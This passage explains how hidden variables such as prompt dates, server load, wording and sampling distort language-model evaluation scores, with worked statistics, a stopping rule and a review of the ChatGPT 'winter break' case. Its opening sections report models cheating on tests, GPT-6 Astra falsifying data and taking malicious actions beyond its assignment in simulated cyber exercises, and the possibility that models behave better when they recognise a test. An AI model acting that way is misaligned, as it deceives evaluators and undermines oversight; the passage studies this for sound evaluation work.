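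If the line did work through recognition, the original 34% may itself combine runs in which Fable 5.2 silently recognised the test with runs in which it didn't. For example, if it had recognised the test in half of the runs and cheated in 7% of those, it would have had to cheat in 61% of the others to reach 34% overall.

### Reading a rare behaviour as a fixed rate

The same problem is more serious for rare behaviour. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 0.10% to 0.27%, but that interval applies only to more runs of the same test with the same mix of recognised and unrecognised runs.

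Suppose the model never falsifies data when it recognises a test, and recognises this one in a share r of runs. Its rate in the remaining runs is then

0.17% / (1 − r)

If r is 50%, the rate is 0.34%, which is still low, but if r is 99%, it is 17%. We can't tell from the 17 cases which is true. Because of the high rates of voiced recognition and the short testing period, Apollo doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

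Recognizing a simulation could also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where the internet seemed reachable. When the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it takes such actions only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, it would take them less often in real use than in the exercises. But the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their assignment.

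## Testing a suspected variable and deciding when to stop

Logs and unexplained variance can point to a possible cause, such as the date in the system prompt or the load on a server. To find out whether it affects the scores, the evaluator has to change it and keep everything else the same.

### Why a correlation in the logs is not enough

Suppose an evaluator finds that scores are lower when the provider's servers respond slowly. The provider may be taking shortcuts that make answers worse when its servers are busy. But hard items also take longer to answer, so slow responses and low scores would be correlated even on an idle server.

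In *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) report a daily rhythm in GPT-4o's scores on a physics question. The average score was highest on Wednesdays at 9 a.m. in Germany, when it is night across most of the United States and demand is probably low. They say this timing is consistent with server load as the cause but doesn't establish it. The peak is weak evidence because they compared 56 combinations of weekday and hour, with about 125 answers each. Chance alone would put about 11 points between the highest and lowest of 56 such averages.

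They propose giving the same question to a model on a local server that no one else uses. If the rhythm disappeared there, its cause would be something about the shared service, though not necessarily the load. An evaluator who controls a server could test load directly by sending it extra requests during randomly chosen hours.

### The experiment in five steps

1. Run identical conditions against each other.
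2. Set the suspect to chosen values.
3. Mix the conditions in random order.
4. Compare the results item by item.
5. Repeat the comparison on fresh items.

*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) follows most of this procedure. It tests how the date in the system prompt affects six open-weight models on four benchmarks at temperature 0, with 96 test items for each combination.

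The first step shows how much the results differ when nothing has changed. When Zahran and colleagues repeated a run with the same date and configuration, every answer was identical, so the date must have caused any difference between runs with different dates. In another of their tests, which measured how often models refuse requests, changing the date changed 10% to 14% of the outcomes for two reasoning models. But 8% to 9% changed when only the order of the requests in the batches differed, so most of the changes probably had nothing to do with the date.

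For the second step, random values show how much the suspect matters in ordinary use, and extreme values show whether it can matter at all. Zahran and colleagues tried both with dates. Switching between two random dates from 2024 to 2026 changed whether the answer was right for a median of 6.6% of items. They also searched about 3.7 million possible date strings for the most disruptive ones. One date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 36.5 points. The Llama models lost accuracy on such dates mostly because they refused to answer, often questioning the date. These dates can't explain ordinary variance because they don't occur in ordinary evaluations. None of the realistic dates that Zahran and colleagues scored caused a statistically significant loss.

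Random order protects the comparison from other conditions that change during the test. Suppose all scores from the same day shift by the same amount, and this shift has a standard deviation of 2 points from day to day. If the evaluator tests one condition on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the shift alone gives the difference between them a standard deviation of 2.8 points, however many items there are. Mixing the requests exposes both conditions to the same days. Strict alternation is riskier than random order, since a provider that sends requests to two servers in turn would send each condition to a different server. Some suspected variables, such as a server's software version, can't change with every request. The evaluator can then randomly assign whole hours to each condition, and should count hours rather than answers as the sample size.

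Comparing results item by item reveals changes that cancel out in the score. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, switched between right and wrong on 20.5% of programming items when the date changed, but its score moved by only 3.5 points on average. If 20 of 96 items switch and each is equally likely to go either way, the score would move by 3.7 points on average, so the changes show no sign of favouring either direction.

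To test whether a suspect pushes results in one direction, evaluators can use McNemar's exact test. Let b be the number of items that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. If neither direction is more likely, then

p = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{min(b,c)} C(b + c, k) / 2^(b+c)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and p is capped at 1. With a date in 1963, Llama 3.2 3B lost 23 items and gained 5 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, so p is 0.0009.

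The test will miss a suspected variable that changes many items in both directions. If identical runs always agree, one changed item is enough to show that the variable has an effect. If sampling makes identical runs differ, the number of changed items has to exceed the number that change between identical runs.

Retesting a chosen value on fresh items guards against picking one that only worked by luck. For each of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, Zahran and colleagues looked for the date that most reduced accuracy on 32 validation items. They found a date that reduced accuracy in 14 combinations, but in five of those, the same date raised accuracy on the 96 test items.

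### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a 2-point difference near a pass rate of 70%, using different items for each condition. The usual formula for the number of answers per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the pass rate and d the difference. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.02, n is about 8,200. Halving the difference would quadruple it.

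Pairing means giving the same items to both conditions, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. If m is the share of items with different results in the two conditions, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (m − d²) / d²

| Comparison | Share of pairs that differ | Pairs needed for a 2-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same items, dates one day apart, temperature 0 | 4.3% | 840 |
| Same items, two random dates, temperature 0 | 6.6% | 1,290 |
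| Same items, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0.3 | 10.5% | 2,050 |
| Different items | 42% | 8,200 |

The first two shares are medians from Zahran and colleagues. The third is calculated from GPT-4.1's results on the LeetCode problems, using the probability 2p_i(1 − p_i) that two independent answers to the same item differ. An evaluator who cares only about a fixed set of items can collect these pairs by repeating the items. For the 99 LeetCode problems, 21 answers per problem in each condition would be enough.

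A small test can miss effects that matter. If 6.6% of 96 items change, that is only about six items. McNemar's test would be significant only if all six changed in the same direction (p = 0.03), a difference of about 6 percentage points.

Testing many suspects makes false finds likely. If an evaluator tests 20 irrelevant suspects at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false find is

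1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each suspected variable then has to reach p < 0.0025, which requires 1.9 times as many answers for the same power. Zahran and colleagues applied this correction to their 24 combinations. One model's 15.6-point loss on IFEval was significant before the correction but not after it.

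An approach that takes less testing is to test all 20 suspected variables at the 5% level, then use fresh items to retest only those that pass. The chance that at least one irrelevant variable passes both tests is just under 5%. But a variable with a real effect also has to pass twice, and with 80% power in each test, it does so only 64% of the time.

### The winter break case

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving shorter answers and telling people to do the work themselves. Some suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down before the holidays, and that it did the same when given a December date.

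Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested the winter break hypothesis on GPT-4 Turbo. He gave the model the same coding task with two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other December. In the post that Willison (2023) quotes, he reported average lengths of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers each and p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that the December answers were 5% shorter but called the hypothesis "not proven".

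Others could not reproduce the result. According to Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, one user collected 80 answers for each month and got a p-value of about 0.089. In van der Watt's (2023) *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo says that Lynch's t-test was invalid because the lengths were not normally distributed. He found no significant difference with a more suitable test. The two accounts may describe the same attempt.

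The failed replications are weaker evidence than they seem. Lynch's numbers imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters in answer length. With 80 answers per month, a t-test would detect a real difference of 212 characters only about 56% of the time. If the December answers in the replication were again shorter, a p-value of 0.089 would correspond to a difference of about 170 characters, not far from the original. About 140 answers per month would have given 80% power. Ximalaya Technology Team put the cost of the original test at about $28, so if that covered all 954 answers, an adequate replication would have cost about $8.

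The objection to the t-test is also weak, because the average length of 477 answers is close to normally distributed even if the individual lengths aren't. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and could well be due to chance. But if the answers were independent, chance would almost never produce even a difference that small in samples of that size.

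The original experiment had other problems. Lynch used a single task, so his result may not apply to others. He compared only two months, so he couldn't distinguish an effect of winter from the effect of changing any word in the prompt. His post also doesn't mention comparing two sets of May answers or mixing the requests for the two months. If he collected all the May answers first, a change on the server could have produced the difference. A better test would cover all twelve months and several tasks, with the requests sent in random order.

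Even a real December effect would not explain the complaints, since they began in November.

### Four responses to a confirmed variable

Once an experiment has confirmed that a variable affects the scores, the evaluator can respond in four ways, and can combine some of them.

| Response | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pin it | Makes runs repeatable and other changes easier to detect | May measure one unrepresentative setting |
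| Record it | Costs little and lets others reproduce or adjust the score | Doesn't reduce the variance |
| Vary it at random and average | Estimates performance over the range of settings | Makes individual runs harder to repeat |
| Report scores separately by value | Shows readers the score for their own setting | Requires enough answers for every value |

Zahran and colleagues recommend pinning, logging and reporting the date, but none of the eleven widely used evaluation systems they audited pins it by default. They also checked 16 papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. None stated the date, although 13 named the GPU.

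Pinning suits tests that look for changes over time, where repeatability matters most. But a repeatable score can be unrepresentative. On IFEval, gpt-oss-20b scored 49.0% with one realistic date and 72.9% with another. These were the lowest and highest scores among about 15 dates, so the typical difference is smaller. If one laboratory pinned the first date and another pinned the second, their scores would differ by about 24 points, even though each could reproduce its own.

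The same problem arises with wording. Johnson's doctoral thesis on AI evaluation, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), compared the values expressed by Google's PaLM models with national surveys. With one wording per question, the smaller model scored 0.29 on a scale from traditional to secular values. Averaging over sets of paraphrases raised the score to 0.59.

An evaluator can average over wordings without collecting extra answers. In the earlier invented evaluation with 200 items, using one wording for every item gave a standard error of 5.5 points. If the evaluator divides the items at random among ten wordings, 20 items each, the standard error falls to 3.5 points with the same 200 calls. To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same wording for each item. Recording which wording each item received allows the test to be repeated.

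Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting ten answers every hour for a week to average over the time of day. That comes to 1,680 answers for a single task. An evaluator with hundreds of items could instead run each item at a few random hours.

Separate scores are better when the variable's individual values matter to the people who use the results. A developer choosing a memory limit for an agent needs the score at that limit. An average cheating rate doesn't describe the agents with a cheating neighbour or those without one. For a safety decision, the score in the worst realistic setting may matter more than the average.

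### Two opposing views

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure variability. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a system that always returns the same answer hides most of it. They distinguish *bitwise determinism* (the output is always identical), *distributional reproducibility* (the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same) and *semantic stability* (the meaning stays the same). They want the last two to be the main goals, but accept that debugging and regression tests need bitwise determinism.

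If a model gets an item right 60% of the time at temperature 1, the same model fully pinned at temperature 0 will either always pass or always fail it. That result is misleading if customers use the model at temperature 1. The consequences can be worse for rare harmful answers. If 1% of the sampled answers to a prompt are harmful but the temperature 0 answer is safe, repeating the test at temperature 0 will never reveal the problem. Sampling 32 answers would reveal it about 28% of the time. Joshi and colleagues are right that a safety test needs sampling in such cases.

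Their evidence on reasoning is less convincing. They report that sampling raised one DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67% to 82%. But they counted a problem as solved if any of 16 sampled answers was right, while allowing only one answer at temperature 0. With 16 attempts, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would solve a problem 81% of the time. The caption of their results table also refers to "simulated values".

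Their experiments compare temperature 0 with sampling, a choice separate from whether the server is deterministic. SGLang's deterministic mode can sample with recorded seeds, so an evaluator can study the whole distribution of answers and still reproduce each one.

Measuring variability also doesn't remove the need to look for missing state. In the example with two groups of servers, an evaluator who treated all the variance as the model's own uncertainty would blame the model for a server fault. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variability to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numerical noise. The two are easiest to separate with a fully pinned model at temperature 0, because any difference between its runs comes from missing state.

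A more radical view is that there are no hidden variables to find. In quantum physics, a hidden variable is an unobserved property that fixes the result of a measurement in advance. Bell's theorem of 1964 shows that no theory based only on local hidden variables can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics, and experiments have supported quantum mechanics. Johnson uses this as an analogy for language models. She argues that an answer arises from the interaction between the prompt and the model, rather than existing in the model beforehand. She therefore treats variation as evidence about that interaction and not merely as noise.

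This reading isn't literally true of a fully pinned model at temperature 0. The weights, the prompt and the serving system determine the answer before anyone asks the question, which is why Thinking Machines Lab could get the same answer a thousand times. A batch size that the evaluator doesn't know is a hidden variable in the ordinary sense, and the server's operator can look it up.

The reading fits a model sampled at temperature 1 better, because the prompt and weights determine only the probabilities of its outputs. But someone with the seed and a deterministic server can replay the draws, and no result like Bell's theorem rules that out.

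Johnson says the analogy is structural and doesn't defend the literal version. She calls the trained weights hidden variables and acknowledges system-level variables that users can't control. She concludes that prompts and answer formats are part of what an evaluation measures, so one prompt and one answer are not enough. This is a good reason to vary the wording, but it doesn't justify leaving server settings unrecorded.

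### A rule for stopping

An evaluator rarely needs to explain all the variance. The search can stop when the unexplained part is too small to change the decision.

Suppose someone has to choose between two models. They test both side by side several times and calculate the difference in score for each run. Let C be the variance of this difference that chance predicts, which is the sum of the two models' baselines. Let L be the leftover variance, and R the number of runs in the final comparison. Then compare the average lead of the better model with two thresholds:

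lower threshold = 2√(C/R)

upper threshold = 2√(C/R + L)

The upper threshold doesn't divide L by R because an unrecorded condition may stay the same throughout the comparison.

- If the lead is above the upper threshold, stop searching and choose the leading model.
- If the lead is below the lower threshold, collect more answers first, because chance alone could account for the lead.
- If the lead is between the two, look for the cause or spread the runs over more occasions.

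For example, if each model has a chance variance of 5 squared points, C is 10. If the difference has a standard deviation of 4 points over ten runs, its variance is 16 and L is 6. The thresholds are then 2.0 and 5.3 points. The evaluator can stop if the lead is 8 points, but the leftover variance could matter if it is 3. If the unrecorded condition changes independently from day to day, spreading the ten runs evenly over five days replaces L with L/5 and lowers the upper threshold to just under 3 points, so the evaluator could choose a model without finding the cause.

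Ten runs give only a rough estimate of L. The upper 95% limit on the observed variance is about 43, which would put L at 33 and the upper threshold at 11.7 points. If a wrong choice would have serious consequences, the evaluator should use this limit or do more runs.

Whether to run another test also depends on its cost. If choosing the wrong model would cost $5,000, and there is a 5% chance that testing the next suspected variable would prevent that mistake, the test is worth up to $250. A paired test with 1,290 items needs 2,580 answers, which would cost about $77 at 3 cents each, so the test is worth running. If the chance is only 1%, the test is worth at most $50, which is less than it costs, and the evaluator should stop.

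The rule doesn't protect against a constant bias. Before a major decision, the evaluator should also change a few of the pinned settings or ask another lab to run the same test.
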